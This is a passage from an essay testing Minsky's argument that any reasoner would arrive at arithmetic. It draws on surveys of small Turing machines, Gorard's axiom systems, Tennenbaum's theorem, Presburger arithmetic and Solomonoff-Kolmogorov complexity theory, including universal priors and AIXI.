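Later searches have been much more thorough than Minsky and Bobrow's. Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011), in *Program-size versus Time complexity*, ran all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols, and all 2,985,984 with three states. The tape ended on the right, and a machine halted by stepping off that end. They ran each machine on the numbers from 0 to 20, writing x as x + 1 strokes, and usually stopped it after 1,000 steps. When a machine's results grew in a regular way but some took more steps than that, they used another program to predict the missing values, and ran some of those machines for longer to check. They counted two machines as computing the same function if all 21 results matched. The two-state machines computed 74 functions and the three-state machines 3,886.

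The most common function by far was to leave the tape unchanged. 1,055 of the two-state machines did this, most of them by stepping off the end immediately, and half of all the machines halted after one step. Machine 1351 also leaves the tape unchanged, but takes 8,388,605 steps when the input is the number 20. *Fractal Dimension versus Process Complexity* (Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil, 2013) reports only about 5,170 three-state machines whose running time grows faster than linearly with the length of the input. The typical small machine does almost nothing, as Minsky and Bobrow had already noticed. Joosten writes that beautiful and interesting structures turn up wherever one looks among small programs, but that description fits the exceptions at most.

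Joosten and his colleagues don't report how many of their machines count. The Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, a January 2026 survey, does give figures. It covers the same machines but represents numbers in binary.

| Wolfram Institute survey, binary input | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| All machines | 4,096 | 2,985,984 |
| Machines that halt on every input | 2,017 | about 1,455,560 |
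| Different functions these compute | 189 | about 18,429 |
| Machines that leave the number unchanged | 299 | 210,792 |
| Machines that add one | 17 | 8,934 |
| Machines that add two | 0 | 14 |

The machines that add one are the nearest thing in the survey to Minsky's A-machines. They make up only about one in 240 two-state machines and one in 330 three-state machines, but they are common compared with the machines that compute a typical function. The two-state machines compute 189 functions, with an average of about 11 machines for each, and the three-state machines compute 18,429, with an average of about 79. More than half of the 189 functions are computed by just one machine. So counting appears early, and many different machines do it.

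Part of this comes from the way the survey writes numbers. Joosten and his colleagues proved that binary input severely restricts what these machines can compute. A machine that visits only the last few digits of a number treats every longer number with the same last digits in the same way, and leaves the other digits alone. The function it computes therefore splits into pieces, each of which adds some fixed amount to infinitely many numbers. This is why they used strokes instead. Their theorem also explains why the Wolfram Institute found no machine with up to four states that doubles or squares a number, so that result shouldn't be taken as evidence about which ideas are simple. No machine of any size could do either under these conditions, because doubling adds a different amount to every number and squaring does so to every number above 1.

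The survey also contains many functions that resemble counting. Of the 189 two-state functions, 59 add an amount that eventually repeats in a cycle, most often a cycle of four. Machines 2289 and 1953, for example, add one to even numbers and leave odd numbers alone. They look like the B-machines that Minsky and Bobrow never found, and they are no bigger than the machines that add one. But applying either machine repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1 every time, so neither could keep track of sacks. Minsky was therefore wrong to place the first B-machine so far down if it only has to resemble counting, but these examples don't contradict him if it also has to be useful for keeping accounts.

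The surveys also let us test the sparseness principle directly, by checking whether small machines that give similar results compute the same thing. With strokes as input, they nearly always do. Two-state machines that agreed on 0, 1 and 2 also agreed on all the other numbers up to 20, and for three-state machines, agreement on the first eight numbers was enough. With binary input there are clear exceptions. One group of two-state machines gives identical results for every number up to 26, but at 27 one of them gives 24 and the others give 0. One three-state machine halts on every number up to 150 but never halts on 151. Minsky claimed only a tendency, which the surveys support, but its strength depends on how the experimenter writes the numbers.

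A reasoner that has a working method usually wouldn't gain by searching larger machines for a better one. Joosten and his colleagues compared three-state methods with two-state methods for the same functions, and only 122 of the 3,414 three-state methods were faster. The Wolfram Institute gives an exception, a function for which the running time of the only three-state machines grows exponentially with the number of digits, while one four-state machine eventually takes at most seven steps. A reasoner short of time would do well on average to keep the first method it found, which supports Minsky, but one with time for a longer search might occasionally end up with something quite different.

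### Gorard's alien mathematics

In 2026, Jonathan Gorard, who used to work with Wolfram, described a much broader search of axiom systems. In about 2017 he had built a theorem prover that became part of Wolfram's Mathematica software. He and Wolfram used it to go through possible axiom systems and see which theorems were true in each. Most systems were barren. Group theory, the study of symmetry, turned up at about number 30,000, logic at about 50,000, topology at about 200,000 and set theory at about 800,000. Gorard reported that there were thousands of "alien" systems between them that were just as rich as topology or set theory but matched nothing humans had studied.

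He spent about six months trying to understand them, partly by mapping how the proofs depended on one another to find the intermediate results that supported the most others. He learned to work with the rules, but gave up without finding out what the systems were for or why anyone would care about them.

Gorard displayed one of these systems. It has a single operation, and if we write ab for the result of combining a with b, its axioms are:

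1. (ab)(ba) = b
2. (ab)b = b(ba)
3. (a(bc))c = b(a(ca))

A reader passed them to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which wrote a script for a theorem prover named SPASS. In less than a tenth of a second, SPASS proved that a = b for every a and b. The system therefore holds only in a world with a single element, which leaves nothing to study.

The proof starts by replacing a with ba and b with ab in the second axiom, which gives ((ba)(ab))(ab) = (ab)((ab)(ba)). By the first axiom, (ba)(ab) is a and (ab)(ba) is b, so this simplifies to a(ab) = (ab)b. By the second axiom, the right side equals b(ba), so a(ab) = b(ba).

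The longest part of the proof uses the third axiom to show that b(ba) = ab. Swapping the letters gives a(ab) = ba. But a(ab) and b(ba) are equal, so ab = ba. SPASS went on for several more steps, but the first axiom is now enough to finish. It gives (ab)(ba) = b and, with the letters swapped, (ba)(ab) = a. The left sides are equal because order makes no difference, so a = b.

Counting theorems wouldn't have exposed this problem. In a collapsed system, everything equals everything else, so every equation is a theorem and the system can look extremely rich. A better test is to look for a table with at least two elements that obeys the axioms. The two-element NAND table obeys Wolfram's axiom, so we know his axiom doesn't collapse. Gorard mentions no such test in his account.

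The reader concluded that many of the other alien systems are probably trivial too. Gorard presumably chose a good example, so its failure is more worrying than that of a system picked at random. But the proof covers only these three axioms, and Gorard may have copied one of them wrongly. Mathematicians can also write down infinitely many systems that are consistent and don't collapse. It is still uncertain how many of the simple ones are rich.

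Even if all the others survived, thousands of systems among 800,000 would be only about one in a hundred at most. Gorard's failure to make sense of them fits both views. Minsky could say that they made no sense because they were useless, and Wolfram could say that they lacked only a history. Six months of one person's work can't decide between these explanations, since it took more than two thousand years to get from Aristotle's catalogue of valid arguments to George Boole's algebra of logic in 1847.

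### Programs that looked for mathematics

Minsky also cited AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to look for interesting mathematics. AM started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly involving sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for altering concepts and ranking the results. It started without a concept of number but reached numbers, multiplication and primes.

Numbers are a small step from a LISP program that checks whether two lists are equal. The program compares the lists' first items and then does the same with the rest. If we delete the comparison of first items, it checks only whether the lists are equally long. We can then treat all lists of the same length as one thing, which is a number.

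Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat's descriptions left it unclear how AM worked, which made it hard to judge how much of its success came from general methods. In their own reassessment that year, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had done well largely because LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short LISP program often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, and small changes to them seldom produced anything interesting.

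AM found numbers, but its language made them easy to find. A LISP list grows one item at a time, as a row of strokes does. AM is therefore weak evidence about reasoners who store information in some other way, though perhaps any convenient way of storing things in a row would make numbers about as easy to find.

According to Walsh, a later program named HR can build theories from only the axioms of a finite algebra. It uses one program to prove its conjectures and another to search for counterexamples, which would catch a collapse like the one in Gorard's system. But its designers had to supply the rules for making new concepts and the measures for ranking concepts by how interesting they are. Reasoners with different measures might build different theories from the same axioms.

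### Two kinds of search

The number of small machines that do something estimates how likely a reasoner is to come across it by trying small programs more or less at random. Adding one does well on this test because thousands of three-state machines do it. An axiom system's rank shows how long a reasoner would take to reach it by going through a list in order, as Levin's method does. In that kind of search, an idea needs only one short version, however rare it is among its neighbors. We can't compare the two results directly, because a machine carries out one procedure and an axiom system only limits which operations are allowed. So logic's place at about 89,000 in the list of axiom systems doesn't make it thousands of times harder to find than adding one.

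Neither kind of search was designed to find an isolated structure, which must have no rival that is about as simple and does the same job. To test for one, researchers would have to choose a job, such as keeping track of the sacks in a store, then collect every small machine or axiom system that can do it and see how else they differ. The comparison of machines that agree on their first few results comes closest to this test, and its answer changed when the researchers wrote the numbers in binary instead of strokes.

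## Whether arithmetic can be changed a little and still work

Minsky tried a version of this test on arithmetic by hand, changing one fact about numbers at a time and following the consequences. He wrote of arithmetic's "stark and singular rigidity" and concluded that nobody can take a number out, put one in, or change a single sum, though some of his examples don't support this.

### Leaving out 4

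Suppose a reasoner counts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on. The rules for addition given earlier make 2 + 2 the successor of 3, which is now 5. 5 + 5 is 9, because 5 is fourth in the new list and 9 is eighth. Each numeral from 5 up now stands for a number one less than it usually does, so only the names have changed, as Minsky said.

We could instead keep the ordinary sums and really remove 4. Then 2 has to go as well, because 2 + 2 = 4, and so does 1, because 1 + 1 = 2. This leaves 0, 3, 5, 6, 7 and every larger whole number, and adding any two of these gives another number in the set. They are the amounts that someone can pay exactly with coins worth 3, 5 and 7. But nobody could use them to count single sacks, so Minsky was right that a small gap in the numbers leads to a larger one.

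### Making 139 equal to 145

Minsky also tried making two numbers the same. If 139 = 145, subtracting 139 from both sides gives 0 = 6. The result is arithmetic modulo 6, which has only the numbers 0 to 5 and returns to 0 after 5. In this system, 4 + 5 is 3, and 2 × 3 is 0.

Arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around is useful for tracking things that repeat in a cycle, although Minsky called such systems "utterly useless for keeping track of real things". If six grain-keepers, numbered 0 to 5, guard the store in turn, the guard five turns after number 4 is number 3. The same kind of arithmetic works for hours and seasons.

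The example also relies on subtraction. A reasoner who only adds can't get from 139 = 145 to 0 = 6. For this reasoner the numbers up to 138 stay as they were, and 4 + 5 is still 9. Only the numbers from 139 to 144 form a loop, in which 144 + 1 = 139. If we make two neighbors equal, say 139 = 140, the loop shrinks to a single number that means "139 or more", like a counter that stops at its maximum. Setting 4 = 5 gives something like the number systems of the languages described earlier that have no exact words for larger numbers.

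So this change doesn't affect small sums unless the reasoner can subtract. But a keeper who takes sacks out of a store has to subtract, and subtraction no longer works past the maximum. In the system with the loop, 139 + 6 and 139 + 0 are the same number, so nobody can tell from the total whether the last delivery was six sacks or none.

### A third sign

As a schoolboy, Minsky looked for a number system with a third sign besides plus and minus. In 1985 he still believed there was none, but one exists.

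Ordinary signs follow two rules: minus times minus is plus, and one plus cancels one minus. For three signs, call them 1, w and w². Let multiplication go round in a circle, so that w³ = 1, and let one of each cancel, so that 1 + w + w² = 0. A number is then an amount of each sign, such as 2 + 5w + 3w², which becomes 3w + w² when we cancel two of each. Multiplication works as in school algebra:

(1 + 2w)(3 + w) = 3 + 7w + 2w² = 1 + 5w

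With whole-number amounts, the three-sign numbers are the Eisenstein integers, a standard topic in number theory. We can picture the signs as three directions 120 degrees apart, so that one step in each direction brings a walker back to the start. If the amounts can be any real numbers, the same rules give the complex numbers, and the three signs reach every point in the plane. Minsky mentioned the complex numbers but thought they had "essentially four signs". They can also be described that way, with 1, i, −1 and −i canceling in opposite pairs.

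The young Minsky may have expected any two different signs to cancel, as plus and minus do. That fails with three signs, because if 1 + w = 0 and 1 + w² = 0, then w = w², so w = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. *Complex numbers in three dimensions* (2000) describes the system you get by dropping the canceling rule. It has the same multiplication table but three independent coordinates. In that system, (1 + w + w²)(1 − w) = 0, although neither factor is zero.

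In a newsgroup discussion started by Golden (2007), *Treating Magnitude as Fundamental*, one participant pointed out that with four signs, where one of each adds up to zero, two nonzero numbers can also multiply to zero. For example, (1 + s)(1 + s²) = 1 + s + s² + s³ = 0. With real amounts, only systems with two or three signs avoid this, but with whole-number amounts, any system with a prime number of signs does.

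With a third sign, the numbers can no longer be ordered in a way that fits addition and multiplication. In an ordered number system, sums and products of positive numbers are positive, and every number except zero is either positive or the negative of a positive number. Every square except zero is then positive, because a number and its negative have the same square. All three signs are squares, since 1 = 1 × 1, w² = w × w, and w = w⁴ = w² × w². They would all have to be positive, and so would their sum, but their sum is zero, so no such order exists. We can still say which of two numbers is farther from zero, but a grain-keeper who used these numbers as amounts could not tell whether the store held more than the family needed.

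This near variant of arithmetic is about as simple as the original, since its recipe has three signs instead of two. It refutes Minsky's thesis that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated. But it doesn't refute the sparseness principle if that principle is limited to ideas that serve the same purpose, because three-signed numbers are good for directions and turns, not for ranking amounts.

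These numbers extend the ordinary integers rather than replace them, with w + w² serving as −1. Every ordinary sum and product stays the same, but the set of primes changes, although Minsky said that nobody could change a single one. For example, 7 is no longer prime, because (3 + w)(3 + w²) = 9 + 3(w + w²) + 1 = 7.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

All of these altered systems except the renamed one break at least one of Peano's rules. A harder test is whether anything other than the ordinary numbers obeys all the rules.

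Under Peano's last axiom, repeated steps from the first number reach every number. This is difficult to state precisely without already having the idea of a number of steps, so logicians often use a weaker rule called induction. If the first number has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number has it too, then all numbers have it. The rule applies to every property that a formula about addition and multiplication can express. The resulting theory is called first-order Peano arithmetic, and any collection of objects that satisfies it is a model of the theory.

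Peano arithmetic looks far from rigid, because it has many models that contain more than the ordinary numbers. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) sketches the usual argument, which introduces a new number c and requires it to be greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proof that these requirements contradict the axioms could use only finitely many of the requirements, and for any finite selection, some ordinary number is large enough to meet it. So there is no contradiction, and there is a model, called non-standard, in which c is larger than every ordinary number. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) shows that there are as many countable non-standard models as there are real numbers, where "countable" means that we can label all the elements 0, 1, 2 and so on.

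But in 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum showed that, in any of these countable models, no Turing machine can always produce the label of two elements' sum from the labels of the elements, and the same holds for their product. Smith (2014), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, proves this for addition roughly as follows.

1. A number can store a set in its prime divisors. If we number the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on from zero, then 10, which is 2 × 5, stores the set containing 0 and 2. An ordinary number above zero has finitely many prime divisors, so it stores a finite set. A non-standard number can be divisible by infinitely many ordinary primes, so it can store an infinite one.
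2. Some non-standard number c stores a set that no program can decide. Number all programs and run each on its own number. Let A contain those that halt with the answer 0, and B those that halt with the answer 1. Smith uses induction to find a c whose set, X, contains all of A and none of B. Suppose program s could decide X, answering 1 for members and 0 for everything else. If s answers 1 when we run it on its own number, it belongs to B, so it is outside X and should have answered 0. If it answers 0, it belongs to A, so it is inside X and should have answered 1.
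3. A program that could add would be able to decide X. To find out whether 1 is in X, we need to know whether 3 divides c. We search for an element e such that e + e + e equals c, or falls short of it by 1 or 2. Division with remainder works in every model, so the search ends, and the remainder gives the answer. Other primes settle the other numbers in the same way. Since no program can decide X, no program can add.

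Any system that obeys Peano's rules is either the ordinary numbers under other names, like the list that skips 4, or a system whose addition no machine can compute. This seems to prove Minsky's thesis.

Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, use the theorem to explain how people can talk about the ordinary numbers and not some non-standard model. They argue that numbers are things we can calculate with, so a model without computable addition can't be what we mean. They also raise the objection that this explanation seems to assume what it is meant to explain, because textbooks define "computable" for functions on the natural numbers. Their answer is that people also have a practical idea of following a procedure with symbols, which doesn't depend on a theory of numbers.

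Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, reject this answer. In practice we do only fairly small sums, and to go further we have to talk about what we could work out in some finite number of steps. Anyone who doubts that we have a definite idea of "number" will have the same doubt about "finite". Button and Smith compare the argument with one from an easier theorem, which says that a model is standard if every number in it has only finitely many predecessors. That argument clearly wouldn't satisfy such a doubter.

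Minsky's question is different because it concerns other reasoners, whom we describe from outside in our own terms. Smith allows that it may make sense to ask what aliens with something like Peano's axioms are talking about, even if we can't coherently treat our own mathematics as an alien language while using it. So the charge of circularity does little to weaken Minsky's argument.

The theorem's assumption is a bigger problem for his argument. The theorem applies only to reasoners who already accept Peano's rules, so it is no evidence that a reasoner with limited time and memory would arrive at them. Every non-standard model also gives the usual sums for ordinary numbers, so the difference would never show up in practical counting, such as keeping track of stored grain.

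Tennenbaum's theorem also depends on which operations we treat as basic. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, restated Peano arithmetic in terms of a single relation, S, among three things. The terms of each version can be defined in the other, but the new one has a non-standard model in which a machine can compute S. No machine can add in that model, because defining addition from S involves checking infinitely many cases. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, extended this to a series of stronger theories, although Pakhomov had proved that this is impossible for the theory containing every true statement of arithmetic. S is an artificial relation built for this purpose, and the theorem still holds under the more natural choice of finite sets as the basic objects.

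Multiplication matters too, because without it we can define another number system that is easy to calculate in. Each number in it is a pair (q, n), where q is zero or a positive fraction and n is a whole number that can be negative only if q is above zero. We add pairs part by part and compare them by q first, then by n. The pairs (0, n) are the ordinary numbers, and (1/2, −3) comes after all of them. These pairs obey every law of addition and order that the ordinary numbers obey.

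### Cheaper kinds of arithmetic

In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that a single procedure can decide whether each statement is true in arithmetic with addition and order but no multiplication. No procedure can do that for arithmetic with multiplication. Presburger arithmetic still allows multiplication by a fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x, so someone whose sacks each hold 40 measures can use it to work out what any number of sacks will hold. It can't express the product of two unknown numbers, such as the numbers of rows and columns in a field.

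People who know all of arithmetic sometimes choose this weaker kind. Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* describes it as the first-choice logic for reasoning about systems with infinitely many states in formal verification, which uses proofs to check that computer systems behave correctly. But a decision procedure isn't necessarily fast. According to IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris, Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that the worst cases take doubly exponential time. For example, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits when n is 10. A reasoner short of time could use Presburger arithmetic only because everyday questions are much easier than the worst ones.

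A small addition is also enough to turn Presburger arithmetic into full arithmetic. *Decidability of Extensions of Presburger Arithmetic by Hardy Field Functions* (Brown and Konieczny, 2026) lists powers of two as an addition that keeps it decidable. Adding squares makes it undecidable, because (x + y)² − x² − y² equals 2xy, so squares and sums are enough to define products.

Other methods save memory by giving up large numbers or exactness. Suppose 300 sacks go into an empty store and 60 later come out.

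| Method | Memory | Reading after 300 go in | Reading after 60 come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 9 bits, and more for larger stores | 300 | 240 |
| Counter that stops at 255 | 8 bits | 255 | 195 |
| Counter that returns to 0 after 255 | 8 bits | 44 | 240 |
| Nearest power of two | 4 bits | 256 | 256 |

The counter that stops gives a useful warning that the store is very full, but then loses 45 sacks. The one that starts again is badly wrong in the middle but correct at the end, because arithmetic modulo 256 allows subtraction. The approximate method is never far off here, and its four bits would be enough for more than 16,000 sacks. Humans use something like it when they see at a glance that 20 dots outnumber 10 but can't see that 21 outnumber 20. But it works only for someone who can see the whole heap. A keeper who added sacks one at a time and rounded after each would never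 get past 4, because 5 rounds back to 4.

### What the limits force

A shortage of memory therefore pushes a reasoner toward less arithmetic. Exact counting is worth the effort only when single units matter, such as when three loaves have to feed four children or two keepers disagree about a debt. Minsky's economics principle needs the extra premise that single units matter. A reasoner with scarce, separate things whose loss does harm needs to add one, take one away and tell which of two amounts is larger, at least up to some maximum. Both 8-bit counters agree with ordinary arithmetic on every sum up to 255, so reasoners who chose different counters would still agree about small quantities.

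Every physical reasoner has a highest number it can count to, but a rule for counting forever is shorter than a rule for stopping at a limit. The one-instruction machine described earlier adds strokes forever, whereas a counter that stops at 255 has to contain the number 255 in some form. So a reasoner who wanted a brief description of counters in general would have reason to ignore their limits and arrive at the endless sequence. Minsky claimed that counting is part of every process that generates an endless chain of different things. The altered systems support this claim, since the three-signed numbers and the non-standard models both contain the ordinary counting numbers intact.

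Reasoners need the rest of arithmetic only for further tasks. Negative numbers help a reasoner who keeps track of debts, and a third sign helps one who works with directions in a plane. Anyone who can add and repeat a procedure can easily learn to multiply, but has little reason to do so before dealing with areas, rates or prices. Induction over all numbers matters only to someone who wants to prove things about numbers that nobody will ever count to. Starting a message to aliens with small sums therefore requires fewer assumptions about them than starting with prime numbers, which mean nothing to a reasoner who has never multiplied.

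## Whether "simple" means the same thing for every reasoner

Most of the searches described so far reached counting early, but people had chosen the form in which each search listed its candidates. Another reasoner might write its rules differently, and a rule that is short in one form can be long in another. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out how much this choice matters. Their theory gives the best formal argument that reasoners with no contact will come to agree. However, the argument is weakest for very simple ideas, which is a problem for Minsky.

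### Shortest programs

A universal machine can imitate every other machine if its input starts with a description of that machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on a given universal machine, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x. For any k, there are only 2^k − 1 programs shorter than k bits (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 2^(k−1)), and each prints at most one object, so fewer than 2^k objects have a complexity below k. This limit holds for every universal machine, though different machines may have short programs for different objects.

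Solomonoff turned this measure into a simplicity prior. Suppose coin flips supply the machine's program. The chance that they spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x, which we get by adding up 2^(−|p|) for all the programs that do so. (If a program has already printed x, we don't count longer programs that merely extend it.)

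To predict what follows x, a reasoner compares M(x0) with M(x1). Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 18 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^8 = 256 times the longer one's weight, so the reasoner assigns a probability of 256/257 that the next symbol is 0.

### Why two such predictors come to agree

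Suppose the shortest program for an endless sequence has K bits. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to M's value for every opening stretch of the sequence, so each value is at least 2^(−K). The product of the probabilities that the reasoner gave to each symbol in a stretch is at least M's value for that stretch, so it is also at least 2^(−K). Whenever the reasoner bets on the wrong symbol, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, and the product at least halves. More than K mistakes would bring the product below 2^(−K), so the reasoner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

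In 1978 Solomonoff proved a version that also covers random sources, such as a biased coin. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) explains it. If the prior gives the true source weight W, the total expected error over all predictions is at most −log₂ W. For a weight of 2^(−100), the total is at most 100 bits over infinitely many predictions, so the expected error must shrink toward zero as the predictions continue.

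If two reasoners with different universal machines see the same data, and the true source has a weight of 2^(−100) for one and 2^(−400) for the other, their total errors are at most 100 and 400 bits. Both totals are finite, so both reasoners' predictions approach the source's probabilities, and therefore each other's, even if the reasoners have no contact and no common language.

This agreement covers predictions but not concepts. Each forecast mixes a vast number of programs, and the two reasoners may give the most weight to quite different ones. Even the predictions converge only with probability 1, and only if a program could have generated the data. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never converge.

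A bigger problem is that no reasoner can use Solomonoff's prior, because no program can compute it. Real reasoners have to approximate it, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) points out that different approximations don't always converge. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam helps to show why. For any predictor that a program can run, another program can produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, this second program checks the predictor's forecast and adds a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A reasoner that happened to try the second program early would predict the sequence perfectly, so it would never agree with the first predictor about the sequence.

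Sequences that defeat a given predictor may be rare in nature, because generating one requires running the predictor at every step, which takes more work than the predictor's own forecasts do. But the proof of convergence assumes unlimited time, so it doesn't cover the time-limited reasoners in Minsky's argument.

### Charging for time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, takes time into account by adding a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. The Kt of an object is the lowest such sum among the programs that print it. This measure suits a reasoner who uses Levin's search, because the time needed to find a program doubles each time the sum increases by one.

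| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 35 bits |
| Running time | 2^30 steps (about a billion) | 2^10 steps (1,024) |
| Cost by length alone | 20 | 35 |
| Cost by Kt | 20 + 30 = 50 | 35 + 10 = 45 |
| Cost under Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2 × 20 + 30 = 70 | 2 × 35 + 10 = 80 |

If programs are weighted by length alone, A gets 2^15 = 32,768 times the weight of B. Kt, which also counts running time, favors B instead, and a Levin search reaches B about 32 times sooner. A reasoner limited to a million steps cannot run A to completion.

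The last row shows that there is more than one way to penalize running time. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which gives low probability to anything that takes long to compute. It runs programs in rounds, doubling the time allowed each round, as Levin's search does, and discounts an output once for a late round and again for a long program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program of length l and running time t gets a weight of roughly 2^(−2l)/t, so length counts twice. This puts A ahead again, by a factor of about a thousand. They also define a second speed prior directly from Kt, which puts B ahead. So two reasoners who use the same machine and both penalize running time can still disagree about which program is better.

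Reasoners on different machines would still agree that very slow programs are improbable. In both speed priors, everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. As the data grow, programs much slower than the fastest correct one also lose influence. Filan and colleagues proved that if a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors a predictor makes using the Kt prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Two such predictors on different machines would therefore disagree less and less often about these sequences. A program can compute this prior, but Filan and colleagues' method takes doubly exponential time. They also proved that no method takes only polynomial time, so a reasoner with limited time could not use the prior for long.

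### Translating between languages

The invariance theorem limits how much an object's complexity can differ between two languages. If U and V are universal machines, some program makes U simulate V. Given that program followed by V's shortest program for an object, U prints the object. The object's complexity on U is therefore at most c bits more than on V, where c is the length of the simulating program. The same argument works in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant, and neither constant depends on the object.

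This settles the matter for large objects. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote Kolmogorov as expecting reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Levin wanted a constant of only tens of bits, because complexity often appears in an exponent, and he thought one version of his own language might achieve it. John Tromp later designed a language with a universal program of 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues also make a rough comparison with early home computers, on which an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. That suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

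The structures that Minsky cared about are much smaller. Picking out one of the two-state machines in Wolfram's count takes 12 bits, and picking out the four-state adding machine takes about 35. A constant of 300 bits is more than eight times as long as the adding machine's description, so the theorem can't rule out a language in which some strange B-machine takes one bit and ordinary counting takes 300. A reasoner who used Levin's search in that language would find the B-machine almost at once and never reach counting.

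But the constant is only an upper limit. A LISP programmer who wants a counter writes one directly, without first writing an interpreter for Turing machines. The evidence from actual languages supports Minsky more than the theorem does, since counting came early both among small Turing machines and in LISP. Logic's place in Wolfram's list, however, depended on the starting assumptions.

The theorem guarantees even less when running time counts toward a program's cost. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can imitate another with a polynomial slowdown. Suppose a translation squares every running time. Program A then costs 20 + 60 = 80 and program B costs 35 + 20 = 55, plus the length of the interpreter in each case. The gap between them has grown from 5 to 25, and with slower programs it could grow without limit.

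### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were more natural than the rest, we might expect every reasoner to use something close to it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to find a mathematical basis for choosing one. He takes an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin flips, then defines a bad machine that prints this string when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the bad machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The bad machine is universal, yet it gives the random string a probability of more than 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine.

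Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. So he imagined a random walk among all universal machines. At each step a coin flip supplies one bit of input, and the walk moves to whatever machine the current one now imitates. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, it would spend little time at machines that are hard to imitate, and the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

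Müller showed that the walk doesn't settle by constructing an endless chain of machines in which the i-th passes the walk to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … is about 0.29, so a walk that enters at the start of the chain has at least that chance of following it forever. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine is a slightly modified copy of the one before.

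Müller also found restricted sets of machines for which the walk does settle. But we can take any such set, rename the outputs of all its machines in the same way, and get another set that works just as well. For example, we can describe the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either order. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for this reason.

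Some renamings don't matter to Minsky, since numerals that skip 4 still express ordinary arithmetic. But a renaming that swapped a counting machine's code with one a thousand bits long would matter, because it would put counting far down the list. To object that this swap is itself complicated, we would first have to choose a machine on which to measure its complexity.

Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff, the theory's inventor, spent a long time looking for an objective universal machine but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective but unavoidable part of what a reasoner brings to the data.

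### When a reasoner has to act

Two reasoners with different machines can at least learn from their errors if they only observe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this fails for reasoners who choose their actions. It studies AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter that uses a prior like Solomonoff's and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

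For any policy that a program can carry out, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but never gives the agent any reward again once it departs from the policy. If the policy is never to open the second barn, a grain-keeper with this prior keeps the barn closed as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. While the barn stays closed, everything the keeper sees is equally likely in the normal world and the dangerous one, so the evidence doesn't shift the balance between them and the keeper never discovers that opening the barn would have been safe.

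With a suitable universal machine, AIXI will follow almost any policy, including doing nothing, and still learn to predict the results of its own actions. So two agents could start in the same surroundings, want the same reward, correctly predict the results of their own actions, and behave differently forever. Someone watching them might easily mistake this for a difference in values.

Adding deliberate exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe an agent designed by Tor Lattimore whose average performance approaches the best possible on any universal machine. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and a reasoner with only enough grain for one winter can't safely take many of those.

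### Whether simplicity does the work

If good prediction required a preference for short programs, any successful reasoner would need that preference. Solomonoff's results seem to show that it does, because his predictors favor simplicity and converge on the truth. Some writers have therefore taken the results to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

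In a 2016 paper, Sterkenburg explains why the results don't justify it. He relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter about two ways of making predictors. One is to take Solomonoff's prior and vary the universal machine. The other is to list all the sources whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, and vary their starting weights, which can be any positive weights that a program can also approximate from below. The two methods produce exactly the same predictors, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights.

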